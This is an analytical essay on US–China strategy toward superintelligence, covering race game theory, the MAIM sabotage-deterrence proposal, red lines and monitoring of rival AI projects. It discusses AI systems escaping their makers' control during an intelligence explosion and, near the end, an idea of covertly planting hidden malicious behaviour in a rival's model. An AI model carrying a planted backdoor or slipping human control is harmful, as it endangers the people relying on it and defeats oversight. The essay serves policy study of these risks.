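# Proposals for a United States–China Settlement on Superintelligence

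## The problem these proposals try to solve

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No known system meets that description as of December 2026, but companies in the United States and China are openly trying to build one. Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and forecasters have published rival plans for how the two governments should handle its arrival. Each plan aims for a settlement, which here means a lasting arrangement, agreed or enforced, on who may build superintelligence, when, and under what checks.

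Much of the urgency comes from the prospect of an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast AI progress driven by AI systems that do AI research. Once AI can do the work of the engineers who build it, each new system helps design its successor, and human working speed no longer limits the pace. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that such a loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite independent forecasts that put the automation of AI research between 2028 and 2033. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown.

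A state that built superintelligence first might gain a decisive lead, an AI advantage large enough to impose terms on its rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could, for example, destroy a rival's critical infrastructure by cyberattack, but the rival's nuclear weapons would still deter the most severe attacks. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader could also find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down its missiles, leaving the rival without a deterrent. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would give a state either advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that the advantage would have to come suddenly, because a rival that saw it building up slowly could keep pace or attack before the lead became decisive.

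Building such systems takes compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ of them. The chips are expensive, few factories make them, and frontier AI needs thousands of them, so an outsider may be able to count them. Most ideas about verification, or how each party checks that the other is keeping an agreement, therefore start with compute.

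### Why a government might race toward something it fears

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which Washington is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and expects that China would then either lose control or dominate the United States. If Washington considers these disasters equally bad, it will go ahead, because going ahead carries a 10% risk and waiting carries a 20% risk. Waiting would become the better choice if Washington could bring its estimate of the chance of Chinese development below 10%.

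The two payoff tables below set out this choice, applying illustrative numbers to a model from *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. The report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military value, but the same logic applies to superintelligence. Each government either shows restraint, developing at a pace that leaves room for safety work, or hurries. The first to succeed gets 10 points and the other gets 2, since some of the benefits spread. Each has a 50% chance of being first if they go at the same pace, but a government that hurries alone has a 75% chance. If either one hurries, both face some harm, mainly from a system that escapes control.

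Each cell lists the American payoff first. In the first table, whoever builds first will probably keep control, so the expected harm to each country is only 1 point. If only the United States hurries, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7.

Prisoner's dilemma (expected harm from hurrying: 1)

| | China restrains itself | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
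| United States hurries | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States scores higher by hurrying, whatever China does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if China restrains itself, and 5 instead of 3 if China hurries. China faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and get 5, although both would have gotten 6 if they had restrained themselves.

The only number that changes in the second table is the expected harm to each country, which rises from 1 to 4 because whoever hurries and builds superintelligence first is now likely to lose control of it.

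Assurance game (expected harm from hurrying: 4)

| | China restrains itself | China hurries |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| United States hurries | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each country does better to hurry only if its rival hurries. If China restrains itself, the United States gets 6 by doing the same and 4 by hurrying. This is an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), which has two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both hurry. Mutual fear is enough to produce the bad one. With these numbers, Washington does better to hold back only if it thinks the chance that Beijing is holding back is above 50%. If the shared harm were 8 points, that threshold would fall to 25%, so a deal needs less trust when both governments believe the race is more dangerous.

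### The argument over which table is right

Much of the disagreement between the proposals is about whether the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, which determines what a deal must contain. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by cheating even when it knows its rival is complying, so a deal needs both inspections and penalties heavy enough to remove that gain. In an assurance game, each government prefers to comply as long as its rival does, so reliable inspections might be enough.

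Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable around the arrival of superintelligence. A state a few months behind might stay behind for good, he wrote, so each would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would fear the other doing so. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, replies to this kind of argument by calculating when a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. Let W be the value of winning with the AI under control, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and p the probability of that loss. A state that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD, against zero if neither builds, so pausing is better once p exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if losing control is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is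 99 times as bad.

That formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race. In this model, fear of a Chinese victory is a reason to doubt that a deal will hold, but it gives Washington no reason to break one that is holding. The model's weakness is that W and D depend on what particular leaders care about. One commenter on the post observed that a leader who hopes superintelligence will let them escape ageing and death might value winning very highly.

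Both of these models treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows one to lead, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a winner-takes-all contest where a small edge in capability matters a lot, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause between evenly matched states is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above a ratio of about 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If one state has an 88% chance of winning at equal pace, it would pause regardless of its rival from a ratio of about 1.4, but the trailing state would keep racing until about 3.6. Between those two ratios, the leader stops and the trailing state tries to overtake it, which the paper calls "Subversion".

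So a trailing China could be harder to bring into a deal than a leading United States. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has similarly complained that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But the model has only a single round, with no inspectors or threats, and most of the proposals try to add one or the other.

A deal also requires both governments to believe that the second table describes their situation. If Washington puts the expected harm at 4 points and Beijing puts it at 1, Beijing will hurry whatever Washington does, and Washington's best response is to hurry too. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite expert statements, polls and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Most of that evidence is Western, so it is a poor guide to what Beijing believes, and President Trump revoked the order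 in January 2025.

The Chinese government may not be racing to build superintelligence. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that it might goad Beijing into one. Some Chinese companies, however, are pursuing superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap toward it in 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment.

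### How far apart the two countries are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of model capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025. The nearest substitute for 2026 is Epoch AI's comparison of closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models, which are now Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

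Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). This is compatible with a lag of several months, since a small difference in score may take months to make up. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. Moonshot had picked the benchmarks, so if anything the count overstates how well its model compares. Four to seven months is a fair estimate of the gap between released models. The gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller.

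The compute gap is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, but Epoch doubts that smuggling could come near closing the gap. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* does not count in its totals for China.

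If AI systems take over AI research, chips begin to replace research staff, and a sevenfold advantage in compute might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. The trailing country would have reason to act before that happened.

### The proposals, and three questions for each

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, carries the blunt prediction that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". The main proposals are attempts to get something better than war or surrender:

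- Hendrycks and colleagues describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.
- Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, want the United States and its allies to secure a decisive lead first and bargain from there.
- Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a joint project in 2023, a single development programme under several states.
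- Scher and colleagues have drafted a halt treaty, which would stop progress toward superintelligence until it is judged safe to continue.
- In one of the two endings of AI 2027, the United States strikes a bargain with China's own superintelligent AI and pays for its cooperation with resources in deep space.
- AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a verified US–China slowdown that moves the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

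Three questions help to compare these proposals. The first is what the parties must be able to check. Some proposals require them both to count chips in large data centres and to notice when a small team has found a better training algorithm, which is far harder.

The two countries must also take some things on trust. Inspectors could miss violations, such as a covert project (AI development hidden from the other party in breach of an agreement). And a country that expects to grow stronger may struggle to convince the other that it will keep its word later.

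The last question is when the parties must make the deal. Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Even with the payoffs of the first table, restraint can hold if it gives each country a higher payoff in the rounds before AGI than hurrying alone would. The extra payoff has to be only about 0.11 points a round when the chance of AGI is 10% a round, but a full point when the chance is 50%. Waiting therefore makes a deal harder to sustain. Scher and colleagues also argue for moving early because monitoring gets more difficult as hardware spreads and AI research speeds up. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Governments may come to fear losing control only when AI is much more capable than it is now, and by then a workable deal might no longer be possible.

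## Why rivals might sabotage each other's superintelligence projects

Most of the proposals start with the two governments agreeing to something. MAIM could start without any agreement, because it relies on what each government is able to do to the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues set out the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. Their argument has five steps:

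1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. If that state lost control of its superintelligence, every other state would be in danger too.
3. Rivals cannot rely on a promise to use superintelligence peacefully.
4. The large projects that could produce superintelligence are vulnerable to espionage, cyber disruption and physical attack.
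5. States that are able to disrupt such a project will therefore threaten to do so, and will act if it goes ahead.

A rival has a reason to stop the leading state's project, provided it can bear the consequences of doing so, even if it has no idea whether that state will keep control of what it builds. The rival faces domination if the leader keeps control and shares in the disaster if the leader loses it.

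### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, since each can disrupt the other's projects and has a motive to do so. They also recommend that governments manage this situation deliberately by keeping AI projects vulnerable to disruption, telling each other what would provoke an attack, and working towards inspections. Someone could accept the description but reject the recommendation, for example if they expect sabotage and want to build defences against it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complained that the original paper does not clearly separate the two claims, and a commenter defending MAIM under their article conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

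The claim that the MAIM regime already exists is hard to support. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, nobody yet sees threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answered Abecassis and other critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, but they cited no case of one government sabotaging another's AI project. The inventors of MAIM were more careful in a TIME opinion piece, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they wrote that they expect it to "become the default regime". That forecast fits the evidence better.

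In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely China is to sabotage American AI development if the United States is ahead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that, if so, China will attack and set American AI development back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington will then back down. The product, 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, is about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. By Delaney's definitions, though, the attacks cause that delay before Washington decides how to respond, so the chance of the delay should be 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and 25% is the chance that Washington also backs down. All three inputs are one researcher's guesses, but even the higher figure leaves sabotage on this scale far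 from certain.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Neither side launched a first strike because doing so would have been suicidal. Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival had attacked anybody, to stop the rival from acquiring the means of domination. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

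| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that a rival sees as an imminent threat |
| What the response is for | Punishing the attacker | Stopping or delaying the project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Each side's population and cities | Each side's AI projects |
| Whether the target must know who struck | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
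| How long the arrangement has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can move to something they can verify |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, including an unmistakable trigger, certainty about who attacked, and weapons that survive a first strike. They argue that MAIM lacks or may lack each one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation, which it does not use. They argue that a state that disrupts a project in time does not need forces that can survive an attack, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a government from pursuing a project even if it would never learn who was responsible.

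This is a good answer on attribution and surviving a first strike, but it does not address the other items on the list, such as whether a government can tell when to act and whether its attack would work. The commenter who defended MAIM agreed that uncertainty about those two points makes it less stable than MAD.

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, accepts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM is pre-emptive and objects to it for that reason. He writes that it "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja call the Cold War parallel a teaching device and say that their case depends on the particular features of AI. Both sides therefore agree, in effect, that the long nuclear peace is not evidence for MAIM.

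### Would sole possession bring domination?

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with superhuman scientists and engineers might invent several new kinds of weapon, but that its greatest advantage would be the ability to develop and field each breakthrough faster than anyone else.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a wide enough gap would open up. China was about six months behind when they wrote, and still is. If progress stays steady, a gap that small may never become decisive. China could also steal a leading model, and nuclear powers could probably harden their arsenals enough to keep a credible threat of retaliation. Delaney adds that even an early superintelligence might fail to disable every weapon, and that a few dozen surviving warheads would deter an attack.

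Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's small gap may not stay small, because a lead of a few months could become enormous during an intelligence explosion, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing ten years of research in one. At that pace, a rival that started its own intelligence explosion six months later would have systems five years behind, measured by the old rate of progress.

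The answer depends on research speeding up that much and staying fast for long enough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that it will. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, the leader has a harder job than the follower, who can also learn from the leader's models. It is also unclear how large a lead a state would need to dominate another. The paper describes AI progress as numbered levels and suggests that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but that a lead of one level might not be enough to dominate anybody. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, with great strength in some fields and little in others. Scientists would still have to validate its discoveries, and factories would still need time to produce its designs.

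However, a rival might resort to sabotage even if it only fears domination. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no government can stake its security on the hope that the leading AI companies are wrong about automated research. A small chance of subjugation would get a government's attention, but it might not be enough to make that government attack a nuclear power, especially if it could steal the model instead. *Against racing to AGI* puts most AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five could keep out the most determined operations of a well-resourced state. A stolen model would be less useful to China if, as Delaney suggests, the country lacked the compute to make full use of it.

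### Loss of control as a separate motive

Theft would not address the other fear, that the leading state will lose control of its own system, and a second copy in another country might make a loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is greatest during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems would have broad freedom to design their successors with little human oversight. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on machine learning, as saying that less intelligent things have rarely controlled more intelligent ones. On this view, even the leader's allies would have reason to object, since their alliance would not protect them from a system that its makers could not control.

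Wildeford and Delaney also worry about loss of control. Mazarr takes it seriously too, but expects a series of separate incidents, some of them very dangerous, and does not think that attacking a rival's data centres would be a remedy. Governments facing such incidents would need better defences at home and perhaps some cooperation with each other. Sabotage makes more sense if a single project might cause a catastrophe with no earlier incidents to learn from.

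Fear of losing control also gives a government a reason to stop its own project. If Beijing attacked American data centres while building its own AI as fast as it could, Washington would conclude that Beijing wanted to win, and Delaney expects Washington to escalate. But Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

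### Why promises of peaceful use carry little weight

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise never to use superintelligence against rivals would reassure Russia, for example. Such a promise faces a commitment problem, which arises when a party that expects to grow stronger cannot bind itself to keep a deal later. Today China can punish a broken American promise with sanctions, arms or a breach of some other agreement. Those penalties would stop working if the United States gained a decisive lead, and China knows this before any promise is made.

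Delaney considers whether the United States could solve this problem by writing rules that forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build another AI without the same restriction. China would then rely on the software instead of the goodwill of future presidents. But Washington may not want to limit itself this way, and Beijing would need some way to confirm that the system contained the rules and would follow them.

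A more hopeful possibility is that the United States would leave China alone because subduing it was not worth the trouble. A war could interrupt an economic boom, end profitable trade and put American cities at risk if some Chinese missiles survived. Delaney thinks the United States might hold back for these reasons even after it had gained the power to win. But Beijing would have to count on every later American government making the same calculation, and subduing China might do the United States less harm as AI improved.

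Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, but concedes that there is too little trust for such pledges to solve the problem alone. They also have the same weakness as a promise of peaceful use, because a government that thought it was about to lose its independence would have little reason to honour them.

### How long data centres will stay vulnerable

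There is a strong case that AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. Training a leading model takes hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in retaliation for an American and Israeli campaign against Iran (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*). Balents calls it the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres. It shows that such buildings are vulnerable in a war zone, but data centres in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be much harder to reach. The attack also came after a war had already begun,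 and Iran had no apparent aim of preventing superintelligence.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney describes compute as very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage or destroy. These claims are compatible. Crippling a country's whole AI industry would mean hitting hundreds of sites, but interrupting one company's intelligence explosion might mean disrupting only the few sites large enough to run it. That smaller disruption would be enough for MAIM, unless the company could move the work to the remaining sites.

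That is one of several ways the vulnerability could fade. Wildeford and Delaney mention training spread across many locations, data centres built underground or in other defensible places, and better algorithms that reduce the need for large facilities. Some analysts want governments to speed this up. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough to keep going through a conflict, and Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure so that nobody can expect to gain from attacking it. MAIM requires the opposite. The commenter who defended MAIM agreed that states would eventually have to keep themselves vulnerable on purpose, for instance by keeping their compute in a few places.

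Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening takes time and money that a developer in a close race cannot spare. None of these writers estimates when the vulnerability will end, but the sooner superintelligence arrives, the more likely projects are to still be vulnerable. If AI begins to replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, it will mostly run in data centres that already exist or are under construction, and companies will have little time to bury or disperse them. If it takes until the late 2030s, a government that expected sabotage would have had a decade to prepare, and its projects might no longer be easy to disrupt.

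### Would governments see the danger in time?

Leaders will sabotage a rival's project only if they recognise that they have a motive and an opportunity. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments now treat AI training as normal business and missile attacks on data centres as unthinkable, and MAIM requires them to change both views. Leaders would also have to be very confident that a rival's AI was about to become decisive, but experts disagree about whether that can happen at all.

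Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that military cyber units prepare ways to disrupt a rival's technology even in calm times. They add that many American security analysts already know these arguments, and assume Chinese analysts are equally aware of them. This is convincing about spying and preparation, but less so about the decision to attack, which would fall to political leaders with much more to lose.

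Some American analysts are considering attacks on Chinese AI projects. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes wants the United States to start preparing for extreme measures against Chinese AI, including military strikes on data centres, possibly before China has achieved AGI. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (2026), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心*, reports that Stokes said at an online event that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Stokes also acknowledged that for decades Washington had not organised its spy agencies to collect technical secrets.

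Beijing appears less alarmed, which matters because in the usual example of MAIM, China sabotages an American project. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see AI as a gradual contest and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. Delaney notes that influential people in China are less convinced than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Russia might have a stronger motive for sabotage, since it has little hope of competing in AI.

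Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely. They also find that a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The leading state would then be the more likely attacker, as in the situation Stokes describes, where the United States is months ahead and considers strikes on China. Covert disruption, which their finding does not cover, could be much more common than war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their view that leaders might take the risk of war only if they believed both that AGI was about to leave them at the mercy of their enemies and that they could use force without setting off a general war.

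A simple calculation shows how demanding that combination is. Let p be the probability that the rival's project will end in domination or disaster, and s the probability that an attack would prevent this. If a general war would be about as bad as domination, attacking makes sense only when the chance of starting such a war is below p × s. With p at 50% and s at 40%, the limit is 20%. If leaders put p at 10%, the limit falls to 4%, and few of them would be confident that bombing a nuclear power carried so low a risk. A cyberattack with a small chance of starting a war might still fall below the limit.

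### Self-defence or coercion?

Even a government that saw the danger clearly would have to justify sabotage to its own public and to other countries. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, all of RAND, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" in an early critique of MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is self-defence, because the state making it is trying to preserve a balance of power. In their view, the rival's bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and could count as an act of war. They expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

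The strength of the self-defence argument depends on the evidence about the project. If a rival has put thousands of AI systems to work on designing their successors and refuses to let anyone inspect the project, the case is fairly strong. The danger of losing control makes it stronger, because a loss of control would threaten other countries whatever the rival intends. But the same data centres serve hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses, and rivals may mistake a company's pursuit of profit for a national bid for supremacy. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, made a similar objection to Stokes's proposal. According to 华侨网, he called it extremely reckless to attack Chinese data centres because of how China might or might not use them in future.

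Delaney observes that cyberattacks between states are already normal, while a missile strike on a civilian AI project would be far outside the accepted rules. A government could therefore begin covert disruption long before it persuaded anyone that attacking data centres was legitimate, and it might never have to admit what it had done.

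## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

A government with the motive and means to sabotage a rival's AI project might still fail to deter the rival from starting it. Deterrence works only if the rival expects to be worse off going ahead than holding back. MAIM's supporters accept that establishing deterrence will take work. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the default as unstructured pre-emption, in which states attack early and on poor information, and they want governments to make it more orderly.

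### Measures to make the threat more stable

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that begins with small covert attacks and ends with open hostilities. A state that objected to a rival's project would start near the bottom, which would give the rival a chance to back down before anyone fired a missile. Delaney lists what China might do to American AI, from the most likely step to the least:

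- cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
- deniable sabotage, such as paying American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI sites
- a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across much of the United States

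States would also discuss red lines, the thresholds that would provoke an attack. The main candidate is an intelligence explosion, which Hendrycks and Khoja define narrowly as fully autonomous AI research and development, excluding the AI-assisted research that companies do now.

The remaining measures concern the data centres. If companies built them far from cities, an attack would kill fewer civilians and create less pressure to retaliate. Governments would avoid hardening them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also let rivals see more of what the data centres were doing, at first by tolerating some espionage and later through inspections, so that rivals did not attack one that only ran chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

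Several of these measures deliberately reduce what an attacker would lose by carrying out sabotage, which makes the threat easier to believe.

### How often sabotage would have to work

Suppose a government values winning the race at 100 points, mutual restraint at 40, and racing only to have a rival wreck its project at 30. If q is the probability that sabotage stops the project, racing is worth 100(1 − q) + 30q = 100 − 70q. This is less than 40 only when q is above 60/70, so the threat deters the government only if sabotage would succeed more than about 86% of the time.

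To succeed, the saboteur must notice the project in time, decide to attack, and do enough damage. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous one has happened, q is only 51% and racing is worth about 64 points, far more than restraint. Each step would need a chance of about 95% for q to reach 86%. The payoffs are invented, but most of the dispute over MAIM is about whether those three chances could be close to that high.

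### Noticing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments are likely to misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence. Spies can count chips and data centres, but this does not reveal a better algorithm, a new model architecture or a way to learn more from less data. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which appeared in January 2025 and needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The surprise did little harm because R1 did not put China ahead, but it shows that intelligence agencies can miss an advance in efficiency.

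The two countries also face different tasks in monitoring each other. China has to watch at least a dozen American developers, whose security is poor. The United States has to penetrate companies with close government ties, in a country where counter-intelligence services have few legal limits. Chinese companies publish many of their models, however. If only one country can see its rival's projects clearly, the rival will be more prone to false alarms.

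Arnold imagines Washington noticing that China is stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistaking this for a rush to superintelligence. Such false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival has begun an intelligence explosion, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where one had begun and 10% of cases where none had. The chance of a correct alarm would then be 4.5% and the chance of a false one 9.5%, so about two alarms in three would be false.

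The threat of sabotage may make observation harder, because a government that fears an attack has good reason to hide its projects. Arnold expects some governments to spread false information that understates their progress. A spy who gets close enough to judge a project can also steal from it, so governments are unlikely to tolerate that kind of spying for the sake of stability. The commenter who defended MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article counted the theft of a model as a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two countries.

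Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least gives states a reason to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because governments would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but without inspections they could not tell when to carry out the threat. A government could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as the trigger for sabotage, since a refusal is easy to observe, but that would work only for sites it already knew about.

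### Choosing a red line

Abecassis also objects that an intelligence explosion is about as late as a red line could be set, and that it might happen too fast for a rival to recognise it and respond. Abecassis gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days to weeks, and they reply that most projections put the time needed to reach superintelligence at months to years.

The length of an intelligence explosion matters a great deal, because governments need time to escalate step by step. If intelligence agencies take two months to notice the explosion, and leaders allow a month for each step to have an effect, an explosion lasting six months leaves room for four steps. One lasting six weeks would be over before the agencies noticed it. Successful early attacks would give governments more time, but only if the explosion lasted long enough for them to attack at all.

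Even a slow intelligence explosion might have no obvious beginning. Abecassis expects each new model to speed up human researchers a little more, so there may be no single day when assisted research becomes autonomous. A developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. It is unclear what would lead those countries to shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

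Both of these vague threats work, but AI research is different. A country loses little by staying well away from a rival's power grid or airspace, whereas staying well away from automated research would mean giving up valuable commercial work. Companies would therefore go as near to the line as they thought safe, and a vague line would leave them guessing how near that was.

Abecassis would prefer a much earlier red line, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of compute in data centres. Both are easier to observe than a model's abilities, which developers struggle to predict and which can improve after training. A model built to be good at programming will also probably be good at AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier red lines with wider safety margins, and think inspections would make them possible. But Abecassis's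 version would prevent advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits, a sacrifice Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### Carrying out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney's main doubt is whether a government would dare to attack, since its rival can threaten to retaliate. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that Washington could mistake a serious warning for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. A small attack would let Beijing show that it was serious without much risk.

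Small attacks are also harder to punish. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller points out that threats of retaliation work poorly against hacking, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not know who was responsible. This makes threats to take the lower steps of the ladder more believable than Wildeford and Delaney's argument implies.

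The lower steps also do the least damage, which is a problem for MAIM. Abecassis notes that developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy of the model. A computer worm that destroyed chips would do more harm, but there is little reason to expect it to reach most of them. Even Stuxnet, which damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have hit. AI chips differ in design and belong to several operators, who could stop a worm by switching off the power.

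Delaney suggests one covert attack that might have a larger effect. China could plant hidden malicious behaviour in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. Washington might then be afraid to use the model for military work, even if the claim was false. This could make it harder for the United States to turn superintelligence into a decisive lead, though it would not stop the country from building it.

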